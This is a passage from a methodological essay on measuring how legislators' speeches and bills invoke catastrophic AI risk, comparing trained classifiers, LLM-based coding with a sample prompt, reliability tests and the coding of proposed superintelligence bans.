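Cleaning the text helps too. In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) removed clues such as the names of news outlets in headings before training small language models on political documents. They also favoured models whose answers stayed stable when the documents were slightly edited. In a hearing, swapping Mark Beall's name for Robert Atkinson's shouldn't change a passage's score.

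The year is the hardest of these to deal with, because transcripts are published late, so the training passages will usually be older than the hearings of most interest. A model trained on 2023 hearings may treat "superintelligence" as strong evidence of an invocation, and so flag officials who are only using the administration's new name for AI to discuss procurement.

### General frames and their limits

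*Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Policy Frames Codebook, which much of the work on frame classifiers builds on. Earlier codebooks often covered a single issue, such as the death penalty, which made it hard to compare framing across issues. The Policy Frames Codebook has 14 general categories, including economics, morality, and security and defence, plus "other". Researchers can nest narrower frames within these categories, which are meant to suit legislative debates as well as news.

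Human extinction would probably go under "security and defence", but so might Dunn's worry that a computer would misuse his banking data. A classifier trained on the general categories can't separate the two. A nested category for catastrophic risk would solve this, but someone would have to label examples of it.

In *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), 19 undergraduates applied framing categories to thousands of newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. They chose each article's main frame and highlighted the words that signalled any frame. They agreed much less on the highlighting (alpha between 0.08 and 0.23) than on the main frame, which is a good reason to label passages with fixed boundaries.

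Card and colleagues argue that some disagreement between coders is informative because readers can reasonably interpret the same text differently. If two coders split over whether Moran's question about AI "that we can't control" is an invocation, the researcher can train the classifier on that disagreement by setting y to 0.5 in the loss formula instead of forcing a decision.

Ready-made classifiers have the same problem with categories. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual News Article Framing Classifier* recognises nine general frames, none specific to AI, and processes only the first 512 words. A five-minute speaking turn can easily run longer, so the classifier could miss a question near the end, where Tokuda's came.

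### The closest thing to an AI-risk classifier

Nobody appears to have published a classifier trained to find talk of AI risk in legislative records. *Meeting the Coming Wave* and, for parliamentary speeches on AI, *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) each prompted a large language model (LLM) instead. *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a "Killer Robots" frame, but it covers news articles and relies on text searches.

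The nearest relative is a set of classifiers that Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, trained to find news passages that present AI development as a competition. Annotators labelled about 19,000 articles, and roughly one in 15 of those about AI used the frame. Ghosh and Loustaunau weighted the classes to balance them. Here are some of their results for paragraphs:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
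| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Attention network | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Guided attention network | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

An attention network gives each word a weight in the decision. The guided version also learned to put that weight on the words annotators had marked as expressing the frame, and its recall rose by 20 points. This looks promising for hearings because it steers the model away from names and dates. Coders who record the sentence behind each label would already have the markings needed to guide the model.

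The F1 of 0.81 overstates how well the system would work in practice, because the paragraphs all came from articles that annotators had already found to contain the frame. The system would have to pick out those articles first, and the best F1 for that step was 0.33, with a recall of about 25%. Running the two steps in sequence would find only around a fifth of the relevant paragraphs. Ghosh and Loustaunau also don't mention keeping paragraphs from the same article together when they split the data, so even the 0.81 may be too high.

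A classifier also copies its annotators' mistakes. Annotators labelled one paragraph as framing AI as a competition, but it is about robots that failed to get out of their vehicles at a robotics contest. The guided model had learned to put weight on the word "competition" and did so here.

### Why Schiff used dictionaries

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, measured ethical, economic and geopolitical frames in US discussion of AI. Schiff considered a trained classifier but chose keyword dictionaries, citing the 0.81 figure and the lack of any test on short tweets. The congressional data are 1,477 tweets about AI that members posted from 2017 to 2019, not hearings. Schiff compared them with 4.9 million public tweets and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

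The dictionaries matched the ethics frame in 413 congressional tweets, the innovation frame in 417 and the competition frame in 187. The ethics frame's share of Congress's AI tweets rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years. Public attention to AI predicted congressional attention to AI overall and to the innovation frame, but not to the ethics frame.

Schiff hand-coded 1,000 messages from Congress to check the dictionaries, whose F1 ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Much of the gap between those scores and the guided model's 0.81 comes from how common the frames were. The competition frame appeared in 7% of Ghosh and Loustaunau's paragraphs, while the ethics dictionary matched 28% of the congressional tweets. If the guided model kept its recall and false-positive rate at a prevalence of 28%, its F1 would be about 0.90. At 1%, a more likely prevalence for catastrophic risk, its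 precision would fall to about 30%.

The ethics frame doesn't measure catastrophic risk. Its dictionary includes "threat", "fear" and "humanity" alongside "privacy" and "bias", but not "extinction" or "existential". Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame, which includes existential risk, gained prominence only in the 2020s.

### Training with a hypothesis

Burnham and colleagues' models need far fewer labels because they learn a general task. Each model takes a passage and a short hypothesis, such as "The author of this text believes AI could cause human extinction", and predicts whether the passage supports it. The training and test data cover about 200,000 documents and 852 hypotheses. The team kept all documents for the test hypotheses out of training, so the test measures how well the models handle new hypotheses.

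Researchers can use such a model without any labels of their own, or train it further on a few labelled examples. One trial tested how well models could find tweets that played down the threat of COVID-19. An earlier team had trained a transformer on about 2,000 tweets and reached a correlation of 0.66 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The larger of Burnham and colleagues' two models reached 0.67 after training on ten random tweets and 0.69 after 25. The smaller one still hadn't caught up after 100.

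Random samples of 25 passages are too small for catastrophic risk. At 1% prevalence, there is a 78% chance that such a sample contains no invocations, so the researcher would need to find examples by keyword first. The codebook is also too complicated to express as a single short hypothesis. It would probably need one hypothesis for the source and severity of the harm and others for stance.

Further training could help most with classifying stance. The hardest test for most of the models involved quote tweets, which often contain two people's opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading LLM, scored 0.29, while Burnham and colleagues' larger model, trained on similar tweets, scored 0.88. The same difficulty arises when Blumenthal quotes Altman's old statement.

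The benchmark has its own bias because, before creating the test set, the team dropped documents where an LLM disagreed with the original human label. This removed labelling mistakes but probably also many of the hard cases. The LLMs in the comparison date from 2024, so the results don't show that a small model would be more accurate than a current LLM.

### When to train a classifier

A trained classifier still has some advantages over prompting an LLM. The researcher can save the exact version, publish it and get the same labels years later. Burnham and colleagues object that companies don't archive old versions of their proprietary models for replication. Researchers can also save an LLM with downloadable weights, but it usually needs much more computing power than a classifier. Burnham and colleagues' own models have 86 million and 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside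 a network) and can run on a laptop. Needing less computing power matters for a corpus like C-QUERI, which has 3.3 million speaking turns, especially if the researcher has to label it again after finding a mistake.

The scores can also be more useful. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* found that LLMs asked to rate texts from 1 to 9 tend to bunch their answers. One gave most of a set of political advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Smaller models fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 labelled pairs matched or beat prompted LLMs. In each pair, a person had judged which text showed more of a quality, such as grandstanding in House hearings. If a is that text and b the other, training minimises

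L = −ln[1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))]

where r is the model's score for a text. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.05 when a is ahead by 3. The same approach could rank passages by how severe a harm they describe.

Scores used to count invocations should be calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 passages with a score of 0.2 are invocations. The researcher can then estimate the total by adding up the scores, without choosing a threshold. Training doesn't guarantee calibration, and class weights and keyword-enriched samples make it less likely, so the researcher has to check the scores against a sample with known selection probabilities and rescale them if necessary.

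Training a classifier this way is a lot of work for a single count of a few hundred speeches. It also requires a finished codebook. If a team decides halfway through that "catastrophic" should mean only extinction, it has to relabel the training passages by hand before retraining the model.

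## Coding speeches with large language models

An LLM can apply a codebook without training examples. Researchers put the rules and a passage into a prompt and ask for a label. If they decide halfway through that "catastrophic" should mean only extinction, they edit the prompt and run the model on the corpus again.

An LLM will code a speech even when nobody has written coding rules. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) warns that LLMs tempt analysts to skip defining their concept and just ask, "Is this a protest?" The definitions it compares differ on whether one person can hold a protest and whether a strike is one. Asking an LLM "Does this senator worry about AI risk?" likewise leaves the concept undefined.

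### From codebook to prompt

A short prompt for the catastrophic-risk rule could look like this:

> Label the passage marked TARGET. Use the passage before it only to work out what TARGET means. Judge by the words, not by anything you know about the speaker.
>
> 1. Does the speaker treat AI as a source of harm, including through misuse? (yes, no, unclear) If no, stop here.
> 2. Is the harm mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction? (yes, no, unclear) Losing jobs, a market or a race does not count.
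> 3. How would the harm come about? (misuse, loss of control, war or race, unstated; list all that apply)
> 4. What is the speaker's stance on the risk itself, not on any remedy? (endorses, reports, questions, rejects)
> 5. Does the speaker present the risk as something the audience should weigh? (yes, no)
>
> For each answer, quote the words that support it.

Each request includes one speaking turn and the turn before it, so a reply such as "Yes, I do" appears with the question it answers. Ordinary code, not the model, decides whether the passage is an invocation. To qualify, answers 1 and 2 must be "yes", and the speaker must either endorse the risk, or report or question it while presenting it as something to weigh. The researchers can later change how the answers are combined and recalculate the results without running the model again.

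Ben Spencer noted in his speech that colleagues had raised existential risk, then called faith in protocols naive. The correct answers for this speech are "yes", "yes", "unstated", "reports" and "no", so it counts as a mention. A model that answers "rejects" has probably mistaken his criticism of protocols for a rejection of the risk, and its quotation will show which words caused the error.

Software can also check that each quotation appears word for word in the transcript. This catches invented quotations, though a real one may still not support the label.

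The researcher tries the prompt on some hand-labelled passages, reads the model's mistakes and revises the prompt. The gold sample for the final test should come from other hearings and stay untouched until then, or the researcher will gradually fit the prompt to it. After the test, the researcher freezes the prompt, the model version and the settings, and labels the corpus.

The instruction to stop after a "no" matters because a model may otherwise invent statements to code. In *The Politics of Predicting the Future*, Lowande and Weiss (2024) used GPT-4o to extract findings, evaluations, predictions and recommendations from congressional oversight reports, which committees write after investigations. They hand-coded 25 reports to check the model's output. Many of the reports only summarised a committee's activities and typically contained none of the four types of statement. The prompt didn't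 cover such reports, and the model made up statements of every type. It also often labelled plain findings of fact as evaluations of policy. Lowande and Weiss told the model to skip activity reports, sharpened the definitions, and repeated the hand-coding until they had minimised the systematic errors. In a corpus where 99 passages in 100 don't invoke catastrophic risk, a prompt with no way to answer "none" could cause far more errors.

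Lowande and Weiss's conclusions also changed between the 2024 draft and the published article, *Partisan Knowledge Claims in Congressional Oversight*. In the draft, partisan teams reported fewer findings than bipartisan teams and about as many recommendations. In the article, Lowande and Weiss argue that partisan teams reveal more raw findings and make fewer recommendations. The article covers more Congresses, so better coding may not explain the change. Anyone who relied on the draft would have cited two results that later changed, which is a good argument for publishing the labels with the paper.

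### Does the model follow the codebook?

A model may ignore the definition in the prompt and label passages by the everyday meaning of the category's name. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, devised seven tests for this kind of failure. Here they are, adapted to catastrophic risk:

| Test | What the researcher does |
| --- | --- |
| Allowed labels | Checks that the model returns only answers on the list |
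| Definitions | Pastes in the definition of "reports" and checks that the model answers "reports" |
| Examples | Asks for labels on the codebook's own examples |
| Order | Reverses the list of stances and counts how many labels change |
| Exclusion rule | Adds a rule that a category doesn't apply if the passage mentions an elephant, then adds an elephant |
| Generic labels | Renames "endorses" as "Label 1" |
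| Swapped labels | Gives "endorses" the definition of "rejects" |

In the elephant test, the model should withhold the label only when the rule about elephants is in place and the passage mentions an elephant. The first four tests need no hand-labelled passages, so a team can run them before paying anyone to code.

Halterman and Keith ran the tests on four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Three of the models did well on the first three tests, but all four were sensitive to the order of the categories. The two models that went on to the last three tests did poorly on the elephant rule and got worse when the labels were generic or swapped, so they were relying on the category names. In one comparison, a model scored better when the prompt gave only the category names, without definitions. On another codebook, the same model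 chose "rally" for a text that fitted the definition of a demonstration, apparently because that word was in the first sentence.

Without further training, LLMs achieved best F1 scores of 0.57, 0.65 and 0.21 on three real codebooks. Fine-tuning on hand-coded examples raised one model's F1 score from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistan data, but this requires the labelling work that LLMs were supposed to save.

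A model that relies on a category's name would be a poor judge of catastrophic risk, since people call many things catastrophic. But these models are now small and old, and newer ones do much better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks from 14 political science studies. All three are doctoral students, and they coded the same 100 texts per study from the same instructions, without discussing them.

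On the seven tasks where the humans agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the humans averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against them. The models also split on the same texts as the humans.

Better coding rules helped both human coders and language models. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to apply.

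These results support using a current LLM in place of a reader who has only the instructions. They are weaker evidence for replacing a trained team, because the three coders had no practice round, and even 0.61 is below the minimum alpha of 0.667 that Krippendorff advises for tentative conclusions. GPT-5.5 also helped to draft the codebooks and was one of the models tested, which may have given it a small advantage. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and mentions of catastrophic risk are even rarer. The humans agreed on more than 85% of the texts in those four studies but had an alpha below 0.45.

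The overlap in disagreements has a practical use. If p is the share of models that label a passage an invocation, their disagreement is

G = 2 × p × (1 − p)

G is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 7 of 13 models flagged Nathaniel Moran's question about AI "that we can't control", G would be 0.497, and the question would be among the first passages for people to read. Passages on which all the models agree need less attention, but someone should still read a random sample of them, because all the models can make the same mistake.

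### AI frames in the European Parliament

Maël Kubli's *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* uses Llama 3, an LLM whose weights anyone can download, both to propose frames and to apply them. The corpus is 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023 that mention AI, with 5,019 speeches and 19,538 sentences. Kubli left speeches in six languages untranslated and used Google to translate those in another 15 into English.

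The work went as follows:

1. The model read one sentence with the title of its debate, wrote some thoughts on whether the sentence framed AI in a particular way, and then answered yes or no.
2. It summarised each frame in ten words or fewer.
3. It read the summaries in batches and proposed categories, 83 in all.
4. Kubli merged and discarded categories by hand until 11 were left, one of them "No Frame".
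5. The model rated from 1 to 7 how well each frame fitted each sentence, then chose one or two of the best.

Two research assistants coded 1,250 sentences to provide a benchmark.

| | Human accuracy | Human alpha | Llama 3 accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a frame? | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Which frame? | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

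Kubli describes the model's score of 0.84 as closely matching human performance, but the model was tested on easier sentences. The benchmark kept only 996 of the 1,250 sentences, after filtering for agreement between the two coders. The human scores can't come from those 996, because the coders agreed on all of them by design. The model's accuracy of 0.79 means it labeled about 787 of the 996 correctly. Its accuracy on the full sample could be anywhere from 63% to 83%, depending on how one scores the 254 discarded sentences. Many of those may have no single right answer, but a corpus contains many sentences like them, and the model has to label those too.

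The scores for choosing a frame don't fit together either. A precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.74 give

F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.74 ÷ (0.40 + 0.74) ≈ 0.52

and the paper reports 0.73. Averaging over the frames can change the result, but only so far. A frame's F1 is never higher than the midpoint between its precision and recall, so if all three averages weight the frames in the same way, the average F1 can't exceed 0.57. The 0.73 must therefore use different weights. One likely explanation is that it gives common frames more weight while the precision counts every frame equally. In that case the model did well on the common frames and badly on some rare ones, which would be bad news for anyone interested in a rare one.

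The perfect precision for detecting a frame also needs careful interpretation. Together with the other scores in that row, it implies that nearly three-quarters of the test sentences contained a frame. False alarms were therefore possible in only about a quarter of the sentences, which makes them much easier to avoid.

The categories are the bigger problem for measuring catastrophic risk. The final list includes "AI Risks", "AI Concerns", "AI Impact", "AI Limitations" and "AI Ethics". Zoe Lofgren's remark about "existential risks to the very nature of our society" could go under at least three of them. Such overlaps may partly explain the coders' alpha of 0.60 for the type of frame. Since "AI Risks" covers biased hiring software as well as extinction, even perfect labels wouldn't show how often members of the European Parliament mentioned catastrophic risk. The same model might have measured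 this if it had been given the five questions above and the neighbouring sentences.

### When the model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for acknowledgements of AI risk in public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. They used keywords to extract 7,085 passages, then had GPT-5.2 label whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, which of 24 risks, with a quotation for each. They didn't count shareholder proposals or other outsiders' views, much as a reported risk doesn't automatically count as an invocation.

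People independently coded a sample of 500 passages. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, depending on the human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans. Saeri and colleagues measured agreement on the specific risks with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that two coders share divided by the number that either one used. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human and from 0.48 to 0.64 between humans.

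It may seem odd that a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, but this is what happens when people make independent mistakes and the model makes fewer. Suppose half of all passages are invocations, two coders are each right 85% of the time, and a model is right 95% of the time. The coders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

The model agrees with either coder more often:

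0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

With chance agreement at 0.5, those figures give kappas of 0.49 and 0.63.

But high agreement can't prove that the model is right. If the coders and the model all read Spencer's "naive at best" as mockery of existential risk, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong. Kappa only shows that the model could probably replace one of these coders without making the labels less consistent. The ranges in the company study also overlap, so the model didn't beat every pair of humans. And Saeri and colleagues had a person review every final decision about whether a company acknowledged a risk. Studies of hearings can do the same with little effort if the model flags only 1% of passages, because people can read all the flagged ones. This removes false flags but doesn't find passages the model missed.

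Human coders sometimes miss references that a model finds. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) used an LLM to find references to political actors, and in Hungarian speeches the LLM found roughly 39% more than the human coder did. Scoring the extra references as errors would have penalised the model for finding references the human had missed, so the paper compared the model's output with every valid reference that either had found. Researchers who count invocations could likewise have someone recheck the model's apparent false positives before scoring it.

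A high test score can overstate how reliably a model identifies a rare category. *Meeting the Coming Wave*, the study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, used a broad keyword search to find 19,411 possibly relevant speeches, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 5,317. Compared with the lead human coder's labels for 538 speeches, the model's labels had a kappa of 0.947, a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 95.7%. Those figures imply about 5 false flags among 377 irrelevant speeches. At the same error rates, more than half the flags would be wrong in a corpus where only 1% of passages were relevant, though most passages there would probably be easier to dismiss than speeches that had already matched the keywords. On a second set of 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, kappa fell to 0.679, and a count of catastrophic-risk talk would depend heavily on cases like those.

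### A score for every member of Congress

One person produced an online survey of what members of Congress have said about AI for about $300. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every current member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the members from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

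The survey found that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, with no clear split between the parties. The search found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The members most worried about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats, though the survey's author thought most of the plot looked like noise.

The search strongly affects these results. The 151 members aren't necessarily silent about AI, because the search favours members whom journalists quote and may well miss a backbencher who asked a careful question late in a long hearing. Repeating the search next year will also turn up different pages, whereas a fixed set of transcripts stays the same. Web pages also tend to carry striking quotations without their context, as with Dusty Johnson's remark about the June 2025 testimony, and the second model can't recover context that the first didn't collect.

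Some of the evidence is thin. The list of about 20 includes Jill Tokuda based on very few statements, though one of them, her question about losing control at the June 2025 hearing, is a clear invocation. It includes Dan Crenshaw for appearing on a podcast in 2023. In the quotation given for Eric Burlison, he calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies but doesn't mention AGI.

The author checked many of the quotes against their sources and found very few errors, then looked over some of the scores and thought them reasonable. These checks are worthwhile, but they test only what the search found. To learn what it missed, someone would have to pick perhaps 20 members at random, read everything they had said about AI in hearings and on the floor, and compare that with the search results.

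The 0–100 scale makes the results look more exact than they are. For China, the prompt defined only three points: 0 for a member who doesn't bring up China or think it relevant, 50 for one who cites it among other motives, and 100 for one who cites it as the only motive. The author noticed a strange distribution in the China scores, which is consistent with the finding in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that models tend to bunch their answers on such scales. The risk scale also has to combine how often members raise risk, how strongly they put it and how sure they seem, so one vivid remark could earn the same score as ten mild ones.

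The partisan result is the one most likely to be repeated, but it is based on only a few members. If the most worried group had ten members, for example, it would include seven or more Democrats about one time in six even if the parties didn't differ. The survey is still very useful as a list of members whose transcripts are worth reading.

### What the model has already read

LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about well-known politicians, and this can influence the labels they assign. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested the effect of party names using 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration five times, once without a party name and once with each of four party names.

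Adding the Greens' name to a statement made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label it "positive". Adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party made them 15.9 points less likely to label it "positive" and 17.2 points more likely to label it "negative". The models also reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties, whereas human coders in an earlier experiment with the same statements had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

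A model trained on years of coverage of Richard Blumenthal's AI hearings may label an ambiguous remark of his as a warning and the same words from a less familiar senator as small talk. The obvious remedy is to leave out the speaker's name and party. *Meeting the Coming Wave* withheld party family and government status, though the text of a speech can still reveal them.

Masking names inside the text can still leave clues to who is speaking. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) replaced identifying names with placeholders in posts by three Spanish party leaders, but kept the names of many other politicians because removing them would have stripped many posts of their content. The placeholders also gave clues to authorship. The one for a political actor appears in about 5% of Pedro Sánchez's posts and in 23% and 25% of his two rivals' posts, where it almost always stands for Sánchez. In a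 hearing transcript, masking Sam Altman's name wouldn't hide his identity if the text mentioned that he once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A sensible check is to label a sample with and without the names and see which speakers' labels change.

The hearings may also be in the model's training data. Altman's first Senate appearance received so much coverage that a model could label its passages using commentary it was trained on, and then do worse on a recent hearing. The gold sample should therefore include hearings held after the model's training data ends. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) found GPT-4o about as reliable as human annotators at sorting parliamentary speeches by topic. It kept its test sets private so that future models wouldn't be trained on them, though this makes the test harder for others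 to check.

LLMs can also give their own estimates of AI risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Kauk didn't test whether these estimates affect how models label what other people say, and they may not. If they do, adding a second model wouldn't help much, because it would probably have a similar bias. Human coders with very different views are more likely to cancel out one another's biases.

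### Changes of wording and version

Small changes in a prompt can change the labels. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, this happened more often on texts that human coders also disagreed on. Explicit classification rules improved agreement more than telling the model to act as an expert. For catastrophic risk, it makes sense to write three or four versions of the prompt that mean the same thing, run them all on the practice passages, and report how far the counts differ. The team should choose the final version before it sees any results by party or year, because it might otherwise pick the wording that gives the most interesting results.

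Repeating the same prompt can also produce different labels. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran every statement ten times with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's alpha across its own runs was only 0.78. The Llama models were almost perfectly consistent, but the better one reached only 0.56 against human coders, so even consistent labels need to be checked against the gold sample. A second model gives a tougher check than a second run. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 label each message using the same codebook, then used the first model's labels for the main results and the second's to check them.

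Replacing the model partway through a series can create a false trend. Suppose Congress produces 10,000 passages about AI in each of two years, and 100 of them each year invoke catastrophe. The first year's model finds 80 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, for a total of about 130 flags. The second year's more accurate model finds 90 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, for a total of about 100. Measured talk of catastrophe falls by 23% solely because the model changed.

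*Meeting the Coming Wave* avoids this by coding its whole corpus with one model version on 6 and 7 July 2026, and it reports the version, dates and temperature. But the version was a preview release, which may not stay available. A project that has to add new hearings every year can either keep using a saved copy of an open model or relabel the old hearings each time the model changes. Relabeling costs money, but it means every year is coded with the same model.

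## Coding bills and laws

The questions that coders ask about a speech are designed for text with a speaker, and a bill has none. The parts of a bill also have different functions. Titles and findings give reasons for acting, definitions set what the law would cover, and operative clauses create duties, bans and penalties. A sponsor can warn of extinction in the findings but regulate something else in the operative clauses, or ban exactly what people fear without mentioning the fear.

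The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, contains warnings of extinction but mostly regulates data centres. Its findings quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping us out, and a question from an open letter about whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The operative clauses would halt work on large data centres until Congress passes further laws. Those laws would have to make the government review AI products for threats to, among other things, "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent job losses, keep electricity bills down and let local communities refuse a data centre. The bill calls for quarterly reports on water use, noise and wages at data centres, but not on the capabilities of the AI they run.

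A keyword count would be a poor way to code this bill. "Catastrophic" appears once, at the head of a list of ten items about industry leaders and experts. Six of the items are about machines replacing workers, and only Hinton's is plainly about extinction.

### A rule for each part

Coding the parts separately keeps the warning apart from the regulation:

| Part | What the coder records |
| --- | --- |
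| Titles, findings and purposes | Whether they put forward catastrophic risk from AI as a reason to act |
| Definitions | Whether a term used in the operative clauses describes a catastrophic harm or the ability to cause one |
| Operative clauses | Whether any clause is aimed at that risk, and whether it orders a study, imposes a duty or sets a ban with penalties |

A bill counts as invoking catastrophic risk if its findings or definitions are coded "yes", and as regulating it if its operative clauses are coded "yes". Stance mostly doesn't matter for bills, because sponsors put other people's warnings in the findings as reasons to pass the bill. A quoted warning therefore counts as an invocation in a bill, though it might not in a speech.

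The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* uses a similar scale for how strongly a text addresses a risk. A text scores 0 if it doesn't mention the risk, 1 if it mentions it, 2 if it has provisions to reduce it, and 3 if it also includes enforcement. On this scale, Hinton's warning alone would give the moratorium bill a 1. The post scored 21 laws, company policies and similar documents on 29 kinds of risk. The average score was 0.64, and only 2% of the scores were 3.

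Software can do much of the splitting. The official file of the Senate bill has tags for the sponsor, the date, the official title and each section's heading. Hearing transcripts lack these tags. But the bill defines a data centre inside the section that imposes the moratorium, so the software has to split that section further.

### The superintelligence bills

Sanders went much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This definition invokes catastrophic risk because the disempowerment wording describes a lasting loss of control. The wording about cognitive performance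 wouldn't count on its own, because it describes an ability but no harm. The operative clauses regulate the risk with a ban and up to 20 years in prison.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, quotes more of the text. The bill would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, starting with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The clause on automated research regulates catastrophic risk because the definitions connect it to superintelligence. A coder who saw only that clause might take it for a rule about laboratory practice, so coders need to read definitions and operative clauses together.

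Coders should also work from the bill itself, not from descriptions of it. Drafts change, and the sponsors' summary came out almost three weeks before Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that Sanders had unveiled the bill. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" in a press release, so that remark belongs in a dataset of statements. Summaries can even add the keywords that coders look for. The forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* quotes an account of the moratorium bill that mentions "existential risks", a phrase that does not appear in the official text.

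The British bill is a better test of the rule because a keyword search would miss the risk. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a proposed UK ban drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, never uses "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". It defines a superintelligence system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This is close to a description of loss of control, but coders have to infer the severity because the definition sets no minimum duration and "circumvent" could mean much less than a takeover. A coder might note that the penalty for developing such a system, up to life in prison, makes this more than just a security bill.

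Software that matches offences to penalties could also make an error with this draft, because section 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

ControlAI wrote the draft with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its page *UK ASI Draft Bill*. So the restrained wording shows little about how Alex Sobel, the MP who took the bill to Parliament, talks about the risk. Sobel is much blunter in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which concerns a separate proposal. He says superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". That amendment would define superintelligence in law, but a corpus limited to dedicated AI bills could easily miss it.

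A US defence bill shows why describing an AI system's ability isn't enough for a "yes" on catastrophic risk. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* gives the bill's official title, which calls for an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Department of Defense. According to BillTrack50, another tracking site, the bill defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar would ban systems that fit almost the same description, whereas the defence bill would have a committee prepare for them until the end of 2027. The title and definition are both coded "no" for catastrophic risk, and a "yes" would require a harm named in the committee's duties.

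Omnibus bills need a separate set of labels for each section, because a single label for the whole bill would be very uninformative. For example, U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos* aims to promote AI innovation, safeguard children, creators and communities, and "stop censorship".

### Counting the same text twice

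Sanders and Casar sit in different chambers, so their proposal can appear in the data as two bills. Companion bills like this are common. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) puts each pair in a single entry, such as H.R. 7548 and S. 3774 on fraudulent advertising. Bills that haven't passed lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and sponsors often reintroduce them with few changes. Committees sometimes copy a small bill into a much larger one.

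Bill Sponsor looks for sections that match word for word, but a single changed date defeats that test. Researchers can instead cut each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and compare the sets:

J = sequences in both texts ÷ sequences in either text

C = sequences in both texts ÷ sequences in the shorter text

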